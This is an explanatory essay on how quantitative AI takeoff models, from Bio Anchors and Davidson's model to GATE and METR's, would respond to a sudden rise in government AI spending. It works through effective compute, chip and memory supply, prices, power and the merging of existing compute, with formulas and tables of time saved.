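# How much a jump in state spending changes AI takeoff in quantitative models

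## What takeoff models calculate and where spending enters them

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it, and then beyond human level. Quantitative models of takeoff use equations to turn assumptions about money, computer chips and research into forecasts of when AI could do nearly all cognitive work. Some also estimate how long takeoff would last, though its start and end points differ from model to model. Money is one of the main inputs, and a government can change it abruptly. If a government multiplied AI spending tenfold next year, how much sooner would full automation come, and would takeoff be any faster?

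Very large state projects have precedents. *How big could an AI Manhattan project get*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost at 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $122 billion today, and NASA's at the height of the Apollo programme at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. If public money made up 1% of AI spending, a tenfold increase in the government's budget would raise the total by only 9%. The spending jump, M, is therefore total AI spending, private and public, divided by what that total would otherwise have been at that moment. M shrinks if companies cut their own budgets when the state steps in.

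The main models are related. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), known as Bio Anchors, estimated when someone could afford the computing power to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. It is now mainly of historical interest. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, built in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added the work that AI does in research and in the wider economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar account of AI inside a model of the world economy, where an imaginary planner decides how much output goes into chips and research. The AI Futures Model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), follows a leading AI project from automated coding to automated research and then to superintelligence. The newest model is in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation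 that measures what AI systems can do. It is deliberately small, with eight parameters against the AI Futures Model's 33, and it dates the automation of AI research without modelling what follows.

### The effective-compute equation

A training run is the long computation that gives an AI system its abilities. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so the models do not count raw FLOP alone. They count effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run at any moment,

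$$E = D \times H \times S$$

where D is the dollars spent on computing for the run, H is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and S is algorithmic efficiency. METR merges D and H into a single series for compute, but the structure is the same.

For example, when Epoch AI published *GATE*, Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 and could perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar of purchase price. A billion dollars' worth of these chips would perform about 10^27 FLOP in a year, ignoring the cost of buildings, power and networking. To illustrate algorithmic progress, Davidson says that one FLOP with 2025 methods may do the work of ten with 2020 methods. If so, a billion-dollar run using 2025 methods would count as 10^28 effective FLOP, measured against 2020 methods. Spending ten times as much, with the same algorithms and the same FLOP per dollar,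 would raise that to 10^29.

A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and in this equation an order of magnitude has the same value wherever it comes from. Ten times the money, chips ten times as cheap and algorithms ten times as efficient all give the same E. (Whether ten times the money really buys ten times the chips is another matter, since a sudden rush of orders raises prices.)

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add:

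$$g_E = g_D + g_H + g_S$$

This holds for continuous growth rates or growth in orders of magnitude per year. A 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites recent Epoch AI figures that physical compute in frontier training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows almost elevenfold. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.56 plus 0.48, or slightly more than one a year. An error in one of these rates produces an equal error in the total. According to the same post, Cotra and Davidson's spending forecasts were close, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%, which was enough to make their dates far too late.

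The equation describes a single moment. Over time the factors affect one another, because money also pays for research, which raises both H and S. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models spending on compute as itself a source of algorithmic progress. One plausible channel is experiment compute, the chips researchers use to test ideas rather than to carry out the final training run or serve customers. In Davidson's model, too, a shortage of experiment compute can hold back software research.

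Two numbers describe how research effort turns into better algorithms. The first is the parallelisation exponent, λ, which lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying a year's research effort by M multiplies that year's progress by M^λ. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research in a year yields only twice the progress, because people duplicate work and some steps have to wait for others. The second is the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done would make algorithms four times as efficient.

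### From compute to the share of tasks

Each model also needs a rule for what an AI trained with a given amount of effective compute can do. In Davidson's best guess, 10^32 effective FLOP (in 2020 terms) is enough to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and 10^36 is enough for all of them. The distance between these thresholds is called the effective compute gap. It is four orders of magnitude in his best guess, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. His evidence is thin and indirect. It includes how much language models improved as their training runs grew and how abilities vary with brain size in people and chimpanzees.

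*GATE* has an explicit formula for the points in between. If a share f₀ of tasks is automatable at effective compute E₀, and all of them are at E₁, then

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log E - \log E_0}{\log E_1 - \log E_0}$$

With Davidson's thresholds, each extra order of magnitude adds 20 percentage points, so 10^34 effective FLOP would correspond to 60% of tasks. Because the scale is logarithmic, the effect of spending depends on the multiple by which it rises, not the dollar amount added. A rise from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as many percentage points as a rise from $10 billion to $100 billion.

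METR uses an S-shaped curve instead. The automated share of AI research rises fastest, per order of magnitude, around the halfway mark, then approaches 100% without reaching it, which is why METR's headline milestone is 99%. The AI Futures team bases its threshold on a benchmark, METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, in human working time, beyond which AI systems usually fail. The team extrapolates this horizon and guesses how long it would have to be for AI to replace a project's whole coding staff.

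"Full automation" means automating all cognitive tasks in the economy for Davidson, all labour tasks for GATE and nearly all AI research for METR. Full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the cognitive work of improving AI, deserves its own name because it may lead to software feedback. In this loop, better algorithms yield more and better automated researchers, who improve the algorithms further.

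These milestones describe what AI could do, whether or not organisations choose to use it. Davidson counts a task as one that AI could "readily" automate if the change would pay for itself and organisations could make it within a year if they made it a priority. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his plainer account of the work, he separates this takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, which also depends on regulation, caution and how slowly firms usually change.

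### Date and duration

A tenfold budget can have different effects on the date when AI reaches a milestone and on the duration between two milestones. A shorter duration means a faster takeoff. Davidson usually measures this duration from when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by value, to when it could take over all of them.

If the run of 10^28 effective FLOP from the example above is the starting point and effective compute grows tenfold every year, then under Davidson's thresholds AI reaches 20% of tasks in year four and 100% in year eight, so takeoff lasts four years. If spending also jumps tenfold at the outset and then grows as it would have anyway, the starting point becomes 10^29, and AI reaches 20% in year three and 100% in year seven. Both dates come a year earlier, but takeoff still lasts four years.

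A spending increase can also shorten takeoff without changing when it begins. If the budget follows its original path until AI reaches 20% of tasks in year four, and effective compute then grows a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, AI reaches 100% in year six. Takeoff lasts two years instead of four.

The example assumes constant growth for simplicity. In the models, AI takes over part of the research as it improves, so growth tends to speed up, and an early jump in spending can have effects that the example leaves out.

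### A jump, faster growth or a higher ceiling

"More spending" can mean at least three things in a model. Bio Anchors has a separate input for each: the cost of the most expensive training run in the starting year ($1 billion in 2025), how long that cost takes to double (two years at first), and the most anyone would pay for a training run (1% of the GDP of the largest economy).

A one-time jump raises the level of spending by a factor M but leaves its growth rate unchanged, so on a logarithmic chart the new path runs parallel to the old one. An emergency appropriation would fit this description if the government sustained it in later years and increased it in proportion to the industry's growth, but not if spending returned to the old path after a single year.

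A lasting rise in the growth rate increases spending less than a large jump does at first, but eventually increases it more. Suppose that spending would have doubled every year and a programme makes it triple instead. After five years, spending is 7.6 times what it would have been, which is still less than a tenfold jump. After six years it is 11.4 times, and the multiple keeps growing.

Raising the ceiling on spending has little effect until spending comes near the old ceiling. In Bio Anchors, that happens only around 2040, so a state's promise to pay for training runs that no company could afford would change almost nothing in the 2030s, however large the promise. If spending were already near its limit, the same promise could matter immediately.

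Davidson models spending mainly through growth rates and ceilings. Spending starts to grow faster at "wake-up", the point when investors and governments recognise what AI is worth. In his best guess, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Spending on hardware research, for instance, then grows by about 17% a year instead of 4%. He says research budgets might plausibly more than double in one step and grow more slowly afterwards, but he doubts that the hardware research sector could use so much money well so quickly.

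### No variable for the state

None of these models has a variable for government. To estimate the effect of a government programme, a user has to represent it as a jump, a growth rate or a ceiling. That choice is a judgement, and the model provides no way to check it.

Bio Anchors refers to state projects only to justify its spending ceiling of 1% of GDP, which is based on a comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Its long-run forecast therefore already includes a very large public effort, though the early years of the forecast do not. In the Full Takeoff Model, a state programme could be represented by an earlier wake-up, faster growth after the wake-up, or higher caps. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can change the model's parameters and see how the forecast changes.

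GATE is harder to use for this purpose because it calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. Its planner chooses the spending path that maximizes the value of households' consumption over time. Policy can change that path only indirectly, through subsidies or taxes on AI research, taxes on hardware or caps on the largest training runs, after which the planner chooses a new path. In METR's model, by contrast, the user supplies compute and human labour as series of numbers, and nobody inside the model decides how much to invest. The user can represent a tenfold jump in compute next year by multiplying every entry in the compute series from then on by ten.

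## How much compute a state spending jump would buy

In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a US national project with an Apollo-sized budget, about $244 billion a year, could carry out a training run of roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would buy half as much compute. The larger run would be about 500 times the largest known at the time and about two years ahead of trend, though most of that two-year gain does not come from extra money.

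### Where the two years come from

Epoch AI did the sum in two ways. The first starts from the price of chips. In mid-2025 Nvidia's H100 delivered about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar. Epoch AI assumed three years of spending at $244 billion, took off 20% for costs other than hardware, and let FLOP per dollar improve by 30% a year. All the chips then work on one training run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their rated speed. A final factor of two comes from using 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones:

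$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times 2.44\times10^{11} \times 2.2\times10^{10} \times 8.64\times10^{6} \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2\times10^{29}$$

The bracket holds three years of purchases, worth $732 billion in all. The first year's chips would supply only a quarter of the total.

The second way is to extrapolate Nvidia's sales rather than start from the project's budget. AI hardware in the US was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, and if the trend continued, the country would buy about $230 billion more each year. By the end of 2027, this hardware would have the computing power of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, which Epoch AI estimates could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

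The two results are similar because the two budgets are similar. Epoch AI notes that $244 billion a year is in line with what Nvidia was already on course to earn from American buyers. The project would therefore add little compute to the country, so M would be close to 1, and it would mainly change who controls the chips. Epoch AI estimates that putting them all under one organisation would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five, which is worth about a year. Most of the second year must then come from using the whole pool for a single run, which companies do not normally do with their own chips.

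The power figure is a weaker part of the estimate. Epoch AI calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. It argues that the government could obtain that much, because companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the Defense Production Act lets the government have its own orders filled first. But 7.4 GW is only about 270 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 1,090 watts each. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumes, that falls to about 560 watts in two years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expects 550 watts in 2027. At that rate the project would need about 15 GW.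 The 7.4 GW figure seems to assume that chips running at 40% of their rated speed also draw only 40% of their rated power.

No single site now planned could hold such a run. The largest in Epoch AI's data on individual data centres is Meta's Hyperion, which is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The project would have to spread the run over many sites, which would make it easier to get enough power but make the engineering harder.

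### The same budget against 2026 spending

Private spending has risen a great deal since that estimate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives the capital spending that four companies expect for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is $740 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the range at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. If a government added $244 billion and the companies changed nothing,

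$$M = \frac{740 + 244}{740} \approx 1.33, \qquad \log_{10} M \approx 0.12$$

A second Apollo programme, on top of what these companies already spend, would add about an eighth of an order of magnitude to yearly spending. How much time that saves depends on how fast effective compute would grow without it.

A fixed sum buys a smaller jump each year as company spending grows. In April 2025, Dean listed the same four companies' announced budgets for that year, which totaled $320 billion. Adding $244 billion to that would have given an M of 1.76, or 0.25 orders of magnitude. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, when the same $244 billion would give an M of only 1.24.

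A tenfold jump would require total spending of $7.4 trillion a year, about $6.7 trillion of it from the state. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, or 3% of US GDP, which implies a US GDP of about $33 trillion. The tenfold budget would take up more than a fifth of US GDP, and the state's part alone would be nearly seven times what the US spends on defence.

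The $740 billion baseline is rough, partly because much of it is not spent on AI compute. By Dean's figures, AI servers made up 33% of capital spending at Amazon and 55% at Microsoft in 2024, and his projections for 2025 average 57% across the four companies. If that share still holds, the four are spending about $420 billion on AI servers. On that baseline, M would be 1.46 if 80% of the state's $244 billion went to hardware.

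Epoch AI assumes that only about 70% of the big cloud companies' capital spending is in the US. The baseline leaves out other buyers, such as Oracle, SpaceX (up to $88 billion in 2026) and the whole Chinese industry.

National accounts give a narrower measure of AI spending. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that the US spent about 0.8% of GDP on AI data centres, hardware and networking in the first quarter of 2026. NASA spending was about the same share of GDP at the height of Apollo, so a public AI programme of that relative size would have roughly doubled spending on this infrastructure.

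| Baseline | Yearly spending | M after adding $244 billion | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending worldwide, 2026 | about $1,000 billion | 1.24 | 0.09 |
| All capital spending of the four companies, 2026 | $740 billion | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| The four companies' AI servers (state: 80% on hardware) | about $420 billion | 1.46 | 0.16 |
| AI infrastructure built in the US, first quarter of 2026 | about $260 billion | 1.9 | 0.29 |

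The last row is out of date, since the four companies' spending rose by 22% between the second and third quarters. The first row is the natural choice for a model of the whole world, such as Davidson's. M stays below 2 on all of these baselines.

### Why chips do not follow dollars

All these values of M refer to dollars spent, and they would apply to chips too only if the industry could fill the extra orders at the old price.

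Davidson thought it could not. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind his model, he argues that after wake-up the world's supply of FLOP depends on how fast the industry can design and make chips, and no longer on how much buyers will pay. His central guess is that the number of chips then grows by about 25% a year (he writes 22%, as a continuous rate). He averaged rough ranges based on the revenue growth of TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips), munitions output in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He describes such numbers as wild guesses.

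For simplicity, he also treats dollars spent on FLOP as a count of chips and ignores the price rise that a rush of demand would cause. In his model, a tenfold jump in spending therefore buys ten times as many chips.

Chip supply now limits how fast computing capacity can grow, but the limit is much higher than Davidson guessed. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dean attributes a factor of about 1.35 a year to better chips, which leaves growth of roughly 85% a year in the number of chips made, compared with Davidson's 25%. Output could grow this fast because AI chips began with a small share of the industry's advanced production and could take over capacity from other products. Davidson had noticed this and doubted that it could last. Dean expects the capacity available to take over to run out after 2027, and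 growth in chip output to slow to about 25% a year.

AI chips already use nearly all the supply of some inputs. Each chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and joining them requires a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. A government could therefore outbid phone makers for logic dies, but for memory and packaging it would mostly be bidding against other buyers of AI chips.

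Packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chip production until early 2025, and memory has been since, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three makers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. The Federal Reserve (2026) also describes memory as a binding constraint, and notes that SK Hynix and Samsung make about 70% of the world's DRAM, which is stacked to make high-bandwidth memory.

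Budgeting for compute does not guarantee that suppliers will deliver it on time. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

A government could pay for new chip factories instead of competing for the output of existing ones, but this would raise supply slowly. Davidson found estimates of two to five years for building one, which could be longer than a software-driven takeoff.

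### Prices and crowding out

When supply cannot keep up, part of a new budget goes into higher prices. A textbook supply curve gives a feel for how much. Suppose the quantity of chips on offer rises with their price P in proportion to P^ε. If total spending rises by a factor M, the quantity of chips rises by

$$M^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

If the price elasticity of supply, ε, is 1, a 33% increase in spending buys 15% more chips, and a tenfold increase buys 3.2 times as many. If ε is 0, supply is fixed and all the extra money goes to the sellers. For memory and packaging, ε is probably close to 0 in the first months after a jump and rises as new production lines open.

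Compute prices have already risen without any state programme. Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and names OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as the most likely cause. It also notes that about $25 billion of a $190 billion capital budget at Microsoft reflected higher component prices, so 13% of the budget buys no additional compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that its national-project estimate leaves out price effects.

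The effect on the world's total AI compute also depends on whom the state outbids. Outbidding phone makers for wafers increases the total, while outbidding Google or Meta for finished chips only changes who owns them. Using the Defense Production Act to put the state's orders first would not change this, because it would not increase production capacity.

Companies might also spend less once the state was paying. If they cut their own spending by 50 cents for every public dollar, the $244 billion would raise the total by only $122 billion, and M would fall from 1.33 to 1.16. If they cut a full dollar, M would be 1, which is roughly the case Epoch AI's estimate describes.

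M would be larger if investors lost patience and private budgets shrank, because M compares spending with what would otherwise have happened, and a public programme would then replace spending that was about to disappear. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five biggest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which means that they invested more than the cash they earned from operations. So far, though, money does not seem to be the main obstacle. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, Campbell Hutcheson judges that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier.

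### Power

Chips also need electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that computation per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips draws about as much power as it used to. Buying ten times as many chips at unchanged prices would therefore require about ten times as much new power capacity. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

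A government probably has more influence over electricity supply than over memory. It controls permits, and Epoch AI suggests that it could requisition electricity from existing plants near a data centre, which would be faster than building new ones. Power stations of more than 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build.

### Yearly purchases and the installed stock

A year's budget pays for that year's chips, but training runs also use chips bought in earlier years. A jump in spending therefore takes time to have its full effect on training compute.

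If s is the share of the installed stock that buyers have added since the jump began, measured along the path without the jump, then the stock rises by a factor of

$$1 + s\,(M - 1)$$

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the capacity at the end of the year was less than a year old. If buyers had acquired ten times as many chips that year, the stock would have ended up seven times as large as it did. After a second year of tenfold purchases, it would have been nine times as large as otherwise, assuming the stock would have tripled again without the extra spending. If buyers had instead acquired 1.33 times as many chips (M = 1.33), the stock would have been 22% larger after the first year.

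The lag is this short only because the stock is growing so fast. If the stock grew by 25% a year, as it might once production hits the limits that Davidson and Dean expect, a tenfold jump in purchases would make it only 2.8 times as large after one year as it would have been without the jump. Davidson's full model includes the lag, which slows takeoff slightly.

The advantage from a one-year spending jump fades quickly as ordinary purchases catch up. If the stock of compute triples every year, the sevenfold advantage in the example would shrink to threefold after one year and 1.7-fold after two.

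Chips also take time to install, so some that have been sold are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

### Redirecting compute that already exists

Davidson splits the money behind the largest training run into two factors:

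$$\text{spending on the largest run} = \text{world spending on FLOP} \times \text{share going to that run}$$

A spending jump raises the first factor. A government could instead raise the second by merging companies' computing resources or ordering the companies to work on one run. This requires no new chips, so memory shortages and factory schedules would not limit it.

There is a lot of room for this. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million). Together the five had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. That is a difference of 0.55 orders of magnitude, more than four times the increase in orders of magnitude from adding $244 billion to the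 four companies' spending.

A government could go further and take over the chips used to recommend videos or serve cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running and the same share of them was in the US, the US total was about 11.5 million, or 6.6 times OpenAI's.

Each company could also put more of its own compute into a single training run. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the national-project estimate's assumptions (100 days, 40% of rated speed, 8-bit numbers),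 the five laboratories' chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, some 85 times as much. That ratio probably overstates the possible increase, since companies rarely disclose the size of their runs and some may well have been larger than Grok 4's.

Davidson reached a similar figure by starting from the world's total compute. He assumes that one training run could realistically use at most 10% of the world's yearly FLOP, for example 30% of all compute for four months. From this, he infers that the largest run could grow by one to three orders of magnitude without any new chips, depending on when the scale-up begins. He guesses that engineering problems would limit growth to one order of magnitude every two years, but thinks two in a single year is conceivable. In his most extreme case, one buyer gets most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with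 100 times the compute of any earlier one.

State money would work in a similar way if it all went to one company. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. An extra $244 billion would multiply that budget almost sixfold, even though it raises the four companies' total by only a third. (The comparison is loose, because OpenAI mostly rents its chips, while a purchased chip lasts for several years.)

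While compute is redirected to one large training run, the laboratories have few chips left for testing new ideas, and their customers go without service. Epoch AI adds that very large scale-ups usually need a series of smaller trial runs first, which take time however many chips are available.

Merging compute also works only once. After one run has used the whole pool, the next can be larger only if there are more chips or the run lasts longer. The leading companies are also reducing the possible gain on their own, by increasing their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A government that waited until 2030 would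 therefore gain much less from a merger. Epoch AI calculates that by then, sustaining fourfold growth at the leading laboratories would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

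## How a one-off jump moves dates and durations

If effective compute in the largest training run grows by g orders of magnitude a year, a jump that multiplies it by M provides log₁₀(M)/g years of ordinary growth at once. At today's pace of slightly more than one order of magnitude a year, a tenfold jump equals about ten months of growth.

### The rule

Suppose AI reaches a milestone when effective compute passes a threshold E*. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth from a starting level E₀ is a straight line, and it reaches the threshold after

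$$T = \frac{\log_{10} E^{*} - \log_{10} E_0}{g}$$

years. A lasting jump turns E₀ into M × E₀ and leaves g alone. The remaining distance shrinks by log₁₀(M), so the time saved is

$$\Delta T = \frac{\log_{10} M}{g}$$

The time saved does not depend on E*, so every later milestone comes forward by the same amount and the time between any two stays the same. The exception is a milestone less than log₁₀(M) away. AI reaches it immediately, so the jump saves only the time that was left.

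| Jump | g = 0.5 | g = 1.1 | g = 5 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1.33 | 3 months | 6 weeks | 9 days | 5 days |
| M = 2 | 7 months | 3 months | 22 days | 11 days |
| M = 10 | 2 years | 11 months | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| M = 100 | 4 years | 22 months | 21 weeks | 10 weeks |

The smallest jump adds roughly a second Apollo programme to what the four largest American spenders plan to spend in 2026. A growth rate of 0.5 is Davidson's average for takeoff if AI gave no help with research, and 1.1 is close to the current rate. Rates of 5 and 10 represent a period in which AI does most of the research.

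The table assumes that all the money reaches the largest training run. If a tenfold budget buys only 3.2 times as many chips because prices rise, the jump saves half as much time.

### Today's growth rate

The compute part of g is fairly well measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The 90% interval is four- to sixfold, and using either end hardly changes the result.

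Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. Whitfill and colleagues put it at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates sixfold, but its results for individual model families range from no progress to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

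If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows two- to sixfold, g is between 1.0 and 1.5, and a tenfold jump saves 8 to 12 months. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for cheaper computation, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25. They round this down to tenfold a year and call it conservative.

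It may well be too low for late 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If each order of magnitude of effective compute still adds as much ability as before, g has also doubled, to around 2.4, and a tenfold jump is now worth only five months. But one company's models are limited evidence for this. With other companies' models included, METR's estimate of the speedup falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times, which would make a tenfold jump worth about seven months.

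g could fall again for two reasons. First, part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects it to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Second, Epoch AI notes that once the leading laboratories' share of the world's chips stops rising, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production. If growth in training compute slowed to the current growth rate of chip production (2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude) and algorithms continued to improve 3.5-fold a year, g would fall from 1.24 to 0.94 and the value of a tenfold jump would rise from under ten months to nearly thirteen.

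A one-off jump would save even more time if private investment stalled. With the growth factors that Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year if investment stopped growing, so a tenfold jump would save a year and a half.

### A higher level or a faster rate

A government may be able to make spending grow faster even if it can't multiply it all at once. An extra 0.3 orders of magnitude of growth a year adds up to 0.9 orders of magnitude over three years, equivalent to a one-off jump of about eightfold (10^0.9 ≈ 7.9).

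The eightfold jump and the three years of faster growth have the same effect only once the three years are over. If g would otherwise have been 1.1, the jump brings every milestone that was at least ten months away forward by ten months. Faster growth brings a milestone that was a year away forward by less than three months and one that was three years away by about eight. With faster growth, only milestones that were at least 3.8 years away come forward by the full ten months.

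If the faster growth never ends, it eventually has a larger effect than any one-off jump. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about time horizons. OpenAI's o1 model had a horizon of 39 minutes, and the past doubling time was 218 days. At that rate, a horizon of one working month was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's horizon had been twice as long, that milestone would arrive one doubling time, or about seven months, earlier. If each doubling took a quarter less time, it would arrive 14 months earlier. For a milestone 16 doublings away, the first change would still bring the date forward by seven months, but the second would bring it forward by more than two years.

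### When private spending would have caught up

The rule is for a permanent jump, which keeps spending M times higher than it would otherwise have been. If a government instead raises spending to a fixed level that private budgets would eventually have reached, the gain disappears on the day they would have reached it.

A company's ordinary growth in spending could soon catch up with a one-off jump. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, if a state raised either company's budget tenfold and then froze it, Anthropic would have reached the same budget on its own after 20 months and OpenAI after 25.

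Milestones before that day still arrive earlier, but the gain shrinks quickly for later milestones. Suppose g is 1.1, of which 0.5 comes from growing budgets and 0.6 from better chips and algorithms. A tenfold jump followed by a frozen budget then adds one order of magnitude at once and 0.6 a year after that.

| Milestone would have come after | Comes instead after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months |
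| 18 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | none |

Any lasting gain would have to come from something the money left behind, such as research results that would otherwise have come later.

### An illustration in three phases

Effective compute will probably grow faster as AI improves. In an illustrative example, takeoff is two orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until then. The effective compute gap between the start of takeoff and full automation is another four orders of magnitude, with growth of two a year. After full automation, effective compute grows by six more orders of magnitude, at ten a year. Without a jump in spending, takeoff starts in year 2, full automation comes in year 4, and the last six orders of magnitude take about seven months.

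| When the tenfold jump happens | Takeoff starts | Full automation | Six orders of magnitude later | Duration of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | year 2.0 | year 4.0 | year 4.6 | 2.0 years |
| At the outset | year 1.0 | year 3.0 | year 3.6 | 2.0 years |
| Just after takeoff starts | year 2.0 | year 3.5 | year 4.1 | 1.5 years |
| Just after full automation | year 2.0 | year 4.0 | year 4.5 | 2.0 years |

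A one-off jump in spending before takeoff makes every date a year earlier but doesn't change how long takeoff lasts. The same jump between the start of takeoff and full automation saves six months, all of it by shortening takeoff. After full automation, it saves about five weeks.

What counts is how fast effective compute was growing when the jump came, not how fast it is growing when AI reaches the milestone. With x for the logarithm of effective compute and x₀ for its value just before the jump, the time saved is

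$$\Delta T = \int_{x_0}^{x_0+\log_{10} M} \frac{dx}{g(x)}$$

A one-off jump skips the growth that would have come next, so it saves the time that growth would have taken. That growth can fall partly before takeoff and partly during it. For example, if the jump comes when half an order of magnitude of growth remains before takeoff, takeoff starts six months earlier and full automation comes nine months earlier, so takeoff is three months shorter.

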